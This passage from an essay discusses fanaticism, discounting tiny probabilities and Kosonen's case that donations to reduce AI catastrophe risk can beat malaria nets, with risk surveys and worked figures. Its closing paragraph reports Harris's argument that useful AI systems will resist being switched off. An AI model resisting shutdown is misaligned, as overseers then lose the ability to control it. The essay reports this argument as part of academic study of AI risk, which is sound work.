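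The other rule gives n happy lives a utility of −2^(−n), which rises towards zero as n grows. Adding k lives to every outcome divides every expected utility by 2^k, so the ranking stays the same. This works well only when all the lives are happy. If each unhappy life counts as −1, ten of them have a utility of −1,024, and fifty have a utility of about −1.1 quadrillion. A one-in-a-trillion chance of fifty unhappy lives is then worse than ten for certain. Russell calls this negative fanaticism, the view that for any certain loss and any probability, some larger loss at that probability is worse. He proves that, given a few further assumptions about risk and value, anyone who accepts background independence must accept either negative or ordinary fanaticism.

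### At least three costs

Harris concludes that a non-fanatic must accept at least three unappealing features, one from each decision, and reports Wilkinson's view that this is probably worse than accepting fanaticism. Russell's first rule shows that the third feature isn't inevitable. Wilkinson rules out Russell's rule by assuming that only the total amount of value matters, wherever it is. Harris's summary doesn't mention this assumption.

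Counting three separate problems also overstates the case against one popular alternative. The donor with the utility t/(t + 1000) refuses some attractive trades, treats large and small stakes differently and pays attention to Egypt, all because utility has a limit. Someone who finds the limit reasonable therefore has only the limit to defend, though finding Egypt's influence intolerable is enough reason to reject this alternative.

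### Lobbying for disarmament

Harris ends with a practical example. Lobbying governments to reduce their nuclear arsenals has only a tiny chance of preventing the worst nuclear wars, whereas medicine for neglected tropical diseases is nearly certain to help someone. He says Wilkinson's arguments strengthen the case for lobbying if its potential impact is large enough.

That proviso is crucial because fanaticism doesn't guarantee that any real project's prize is large enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that a donation to tropical medicine would save one life for certain, while the same money spent on lobbying has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a war that would kill all eight billion of us. The lobbying saves eight lives in expectation, so expected value favours it. The cautious donor who squares every probability is also a fanatic, but values the lobbying at less than a hundred-millionth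 of a life and pays for the medicine. At odds of one in 100 billion, even expected value favours the medicine, unless preventing the war would also save the lives of future generations.

People can also support a long shot without being fanatics. Russell describes Kayla, who misses her mother's birthday party because her grandfather will be there and her cough, though probably an allergy, might be COVID-19. Her sacrifice is sensible even though it will very likely achieve nothing. A non-fanatic can think the same about disarmament if its chance of success is above the level they consider too small to matter.

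## Ignoring tiny probabilities and the case for reducing AI risk

Nicolaus Bernoulli, who invented the St Petersburg game, proposed counting very small probabilities as zero, and later writers suggested thresholds. The Comte de Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, which was a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within the day and a risk that reasonable people ignore. The Marquis de Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's chance of dying within the day and a 37-year-old's, which he thought nobody would worry about. The philosopher Bradley Monton prefers about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of a fair coin landing tails 50 times in a row, but he thinks reasonable people can choose different thresholds.

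In her doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, which contains her paper on the far future, Kosonen (2022) argues that people who ignore tiny probabilities can still be longtermists. She answers three possible objections: that the risks of extinction are too small to count, that the likely future is too small to matter much, and that no single person can make a difference.

### Naive and tail discounting

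Under naive discounting, you ignore every outcome whose probability is below a threshold, scale up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and compare expected values as usual. This deals with Pascal's mugger, but the answer depends on how finely you describe the outcomes. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century and every hour is equally dangerous. A century has about 877,000 hours, so the chance of a catastrophe in any particular hour is about 1 in 9 million, which both Buffon and Condorcet would ignore. Someone who listed the outcomes hour by hour would therefore ignore a one-in-ten risk. Kosonen thinks any acceptable way of describing outcomes must avoid this, but she can't find one that isn't arbitrary.

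Tail discounting avoids the problem. You rank a prospect's possible outcomes from worst to best, remove the threshold probability from each end, and compare what is left. Dividing the outcomes more finely makes no difference because it doesn't change their order. The mugger's thousand quadrillion happy days are still at the best end, so you still ignore them.

Human extinction probably isn't at either end of the range from worst to best outcomes. Kosonen thinks the future has a real chance of being worse than extinction, because of human and animal suffering, and a real chance of being better. If so, extinction is somewhere in the middle and counts in full, however unlikely it is. Reducing its probability by even 1 in 10 billion also counts. Even if nothing could be worse than extinction, Buffon's slice would exclude only a tenth of a 0.1% risk, so a donor who slightly reduced the risk would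 still get credit for it.

In her interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen acknowledges a serious problem with tail discounting. People who follow it are open to a money pump, a series of offers that leaves them paying for something they could have kept for free.

### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

Kosonen takes her most cautious figure from Greaves and MacAskill, who estimate at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse over the next 100 years, which is ten times Buffon's threshold. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1 in 10. Kosonen's estimate for extinction by asteroid is 1 in 15 billion, which Buffon and Condorcet would both ignore. The figure she uses for pandemics is 1 in 22,000, which only Buffon would ignore.

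Most recent estimates for AI are well above 0.1%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The question's wording doesn't seem to explain the median, since AI Impacts' *FAQ* from October 2025 reports medians of 5% for three versions and 10% for a fourth.

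Kauk put the same question to 241 language models in November 2026, and their median answer was 10%. He thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published surveys, so their agreement adds little evidence.

Prominent individuals tend to give higher numbers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, though Hinton says that anyone who gives such a number is making "a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, thinks such an outcome is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within ten years above 10%, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes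 More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026).

These people were estimating different things. The survey's question has no deadline, and it counts permanent disempowerment, which many people could survive. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes much smaller disasters. Late in 2025, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed, with a catastrophe defined as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Humanity would recover from most disasters of that size, so these percentages can't be used as estimates of the chance of extinction.

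Still, nobody needs a precise estimate to answer the claim that AI risk is too small to count. A critic who uses Condorcet's threshold has to put the risk below 1 in 144,768 to ignore it. Some of the surveyed researchers answered 0%, but most gave estimates far above that threshold.

### Why 182 years of survival becomes 265

The critic next argues that AI safety matters so much only because people imagine trillions of descendants in space or inside computers, and that if we ignore those unlikely futures, there are too few future people for longtermism to be true. Kosonen tests this with the example of a donor, Shivani, who has $10,000. If Shivani gives it to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets, she saves 2.5 lives in expectation, at a little over $4,000 each.

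Kosonen assumes that $1 billion spent on AI safety would remove 1% of a 0.1% risk, a reduction of 1 in 100,000. Shivani's share of the money is also 1 in 100,000, so she reduces the risk by 1 in 10 billion. To save more than 2.5 future lives in expectation, she needs the future to contain more than 25 billion lives. Kosonen makes similar calculations for asteroids and pandemics.

| Use of $10,000 | Reduction in extinction risk this century | Future lives needed to match the nets | How long humanity must expect to survive |
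|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 83,000 trillion | 600 million years |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion | 900,000 years |
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion | 265 years |

The last figure looks wrong at first. Kosonen assumes a steady population of 11 billion people who each live for 80 years, which makes 137.5 million new lives a year. At that rate, 25 billion lives take about 182 years. Varley's EA Forum summary gives 265 years and doesn't explain the difference.

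The explanation is that Kosonen counts only lives in the far future, which she takes to begin 100 years from now, and that humanity might not last that long. She assumes the same risk of extinction every year. If the risk is 0.377%, humanity can expect to survive for 1/0.00377, or about 265, years. It has a 68.5% chance of getting through the first century. If it does, it can expect another 265 years from that point, because the yearly risk hasn't changed. The expected number of years *after* the first century is therefore 0.685 × 265, or about 182. (The other 83 years are the expected part of the first century.)

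Kosonen calculates that the first 2,000 years contribute 264 of this total of 265, so ignoring the small chance that humanity lasts longer barely changes it. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 risk of existential catastrophe this century is equivalent to about 0.18% a year, less than half the 0.377% that Kosonen's sum allows. If that risk continued forever, humanity could expect about 457 years after the first century, with 63 billion lives in them. That is enough lives to make the case for AI safety, but far too few for asteroid detection.

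The calculation changes a lot if the risk is 5%, the survey's median. Shivani's donation then reduces the risk by 1 in 200 million, and matches the nets if there are only 500 million future lives, less than four years' worth. If the catastrophe would also kill all eight billion people alive today, she saves 40 of them in expectation. That is more than the nets would save, even without counting future lives. With a 0.1% risk, she saves only 0.8 present lives, so the choice depends on future generations. The nets and AI safety break even on present lives alone at a risk of about 0.3%. Kosonen points out that reducing extinction risk can be the right choice even if longtermism is false, and this seems to hold at a 5% risk.

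A higher risk doesn't necessarily make the *longtermist* case stronger, because it also shortens the future. Kosonen describes a simple model, also examined by Thorstad, in which every century has the same risk and the same value. Removing a fraction of this century's risk is then worth that fraction of one century, whatever the risk is. Kosonen assumes that a century contains about 14 billion lives, so if AI were the only threat, Shivani's relative reduction of 1 in 10 million would be worth about 1,400 lives whether the risk was 0.1% or 5%. The far future becomes much more valuable if we are in an unusually dangerous period that will soon end, but Thorstad thinks we probably aren't.

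All these results depend on the assumption that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk. Kosonen takes this figure from Greaves and MacAskill, who call it plausible, but nobody has measured it. If the true figure is 0.01%, Shivani needs a hundred times as many future lives, or 50 billion even if the risk is 5%.

### One donor's chance

The surveys are about the chance of a catastrophe. The chance that a particular donation prevents one is much smaller, and a critic can ignore that chance while still taking the risk of catastrophe into account.

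| | If the AI risk is 0.1% | If the AI risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that $10,000 prevents the catastrophe | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 200 million |
| Chance that $1 billion prevents it | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

Shivani's chance is below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds in both columns. If the effect is proportional to the amount given, she would have to give about $690 million to reach Condorcet's threshold at a 0.1% risk, or $14 million at 5%. Kosonen considers this argument the strongest of the three against longtermism. It doesn't work for everyone who discounts tiny probabilities, though, since even 1 in 10 billion is 200,000 times Monton's threshold.

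A critic can turn the complaint into a rule by sorting the ways the world might be into three groups: AI causes a catastrophe whatever Shivani does, AI causes no catastrophe whatever she does, or her donation determines whether it causes one. The critic ignores the third group because it is so improbable, and donating to nets is better in the other two.

Kosonen objects that this way of sorting is arbitrary. If you divided the third group according to exactly how the catastrophe would unfold, the probability of each part could fall below the threshold even if Shivani had a good chance of making a difference. Comparing options two at a time also leads to circular preferences. Kosonen's example uses an AI risk of 5% and an unrealistically high threshold of 2%.

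| Option | Lives saved now | Remaining risk of AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 2 | 5% |
| Mixed programme | 1 | 4% |
| AI safety only | 0 | 3% |

AI safety is better than the nets, because a two-point difference in risk is large enough to count. The nets are better than the mixed programme, because they save an extra life and a one-point difference in risk is too small to count. The mixed programme is better than AI safety for the same reason. Tarsney's anti-fanatic ended up with a similar circular ranking. The critic could avoid the circle by comparing all three options at once, but then the nets come out best, even though they are worse than AI safety when those are the only two options.

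### Counting the group's chance

In a more general reply, Kosonen imagines an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. There are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of success and a small cost to launch. As an invented example, suppose there are 100,000 systems, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance. If all of them launch, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. But an operator who uses Buffon's threshold ignores a 1 in 20,000 chance and doesn't launch, to save the cost. If every operator does the same, no system launches and the asteroid almost certainly hits.

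People who maximise expected value would launch, because a 1 in 20,000 chance of saving everyone is worth far more than the cost. They can defend voting in the same way, since one vote is very unlikely to decide an election but would affect millions of people if it did. People who ignore small chances can't use this defence. Kosonen thinks they have to consider whether everyone facing the choice has a large enough combined chance of making a difference. If they do, she argues, they should also count the group's chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. If they refuse, their theory implies that they should let the asteroid hit, which is a good reason to reject the theory.

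The AI case is less clear-cut than the asteroid case. Kosonen's group spends $1 billion and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe, so it will almost certainly make no difference either. That chance passes Condorcet's threshold but is ten times too small for Buffon's. If the risk of catastrophe is 5%, the group's chance rises to 1 in 2,000 and passes both. A bigger group has a better chance of preventing the catastrophe, but that chance can't exceed the risk that it would otherwise happen. If the risk is 0.1%, the group has to remove a tenth of it to meet Buffon's threshold, however much money it has.

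The chance that anyone gets the reward from Pascal's mugger stays tiny no matter how many people pay him, because either he has magical powers or he doesn't.

A reader of Varley's summary objected that a consequentialist who cares only about welfare has no reason to count the group's chance, because such a person compares the probable results of their own options, and "everyone donates" isn't one of them. Kosonen mentions ways around this, including rule consequentialism, under which you follow the rules that would have the best results if people accepted them. The reader replied that he can't choose what rules other people follow. Kosonen also suggests evidential decision theory, under which you treat your own choice as evidence about what similar people will do. The reader finds this plausible but doubts that it makes enough difference unless there are very many similar agents, perhaps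 across a multiverse.

The objection is a good one, but it weakens probability discounting more than it weakens the case for AI safety. An operator who looks only at their own options still has a 1 in 20,000 chance of saving the world, and has a reason to ignore that chance only if they already discount small probabilities. Without appealing to the group's chance, a discounter can't explain why each operator should try to stop the asteroid. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, similarly argues that it is hard to find a rule that excludes longtermist projects without also excluding seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. He adds that it would be naive to put preventing extinction above everything else at odds of one in a quadrillion.

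If you count the group's chance, whether you should launch now depends on how many other people face the same choice, perhaps including people on distant planets. This should trouble anyone who rejected fanaticism's rivals because their verdicts depend on what happened in ancient Egypt. Kosonen admits that it is also unclear who belongs to the group and how anyone could know what choices the others face.

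### Harris on the far future and AI

In his summary of Thorstad's "The scope of longtermism", Harris reports reasons for doubt that don't depend on probability thresholds. Thorstad argues that long-term effects seldom dominate our decisions, partly because most effects fade. Fifty years after the bombing of cities in Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no remaining effect on population, poverty or consumption. Even when effects last, we are bad at predicting whether they will be good or bad, so the possible benefits and harms tend to cancel out. We also often can't choose the option with the best long-term effects because we fail to think of it.

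Thorstad makes an exception for the Spaceguard programme, which tracks asteroids, because extinction is permanent, astronomers can predict orbits far ahead, and people thought of the programme and carried it out. A reader of Harris's summary suggested that effective altruists already concentrate on extinction because its permanence means nobody has to forecast what happens afterwards.

AI safety shares only some of these advantages. Extinction by AI would be just as permanent, and people have thought of trying to prevent it. But nobody can predict the effect of a grant for AI research as reliably as astronomers predict an orbit, and some grants may make matters worse. Suppose Shivani's donation has a 55% chance of reducing the risk by 1 in 10 billion and a 45% chance of increasing it by the same amount. The expected reduction is then only a tenth as large, so she needs 250 billion future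 lives instead of 25 billion for her donation to match the nets.

On his Future of Life Institute profile, Harris writes that insofar as AI threatens extinction, disempowerment, permanent totalitarianism or other large losses to humanity's future, "it is worth taking these risks seriously". He gives no probability and doesn't mention fanaticism. The profile also describes a paper in progress on whether we could switch off a dangerous AI system. Harris argues that systems that let us switch them off will choose stochastically dominated options and so won't be useful, while useful systems will resist being switched off. If he is right, we have less reason to rely on switching off dangerous systems, and we can be less confident that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk.

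His summary of Wilkinson's paper doesn't discuss AI catastrophe.
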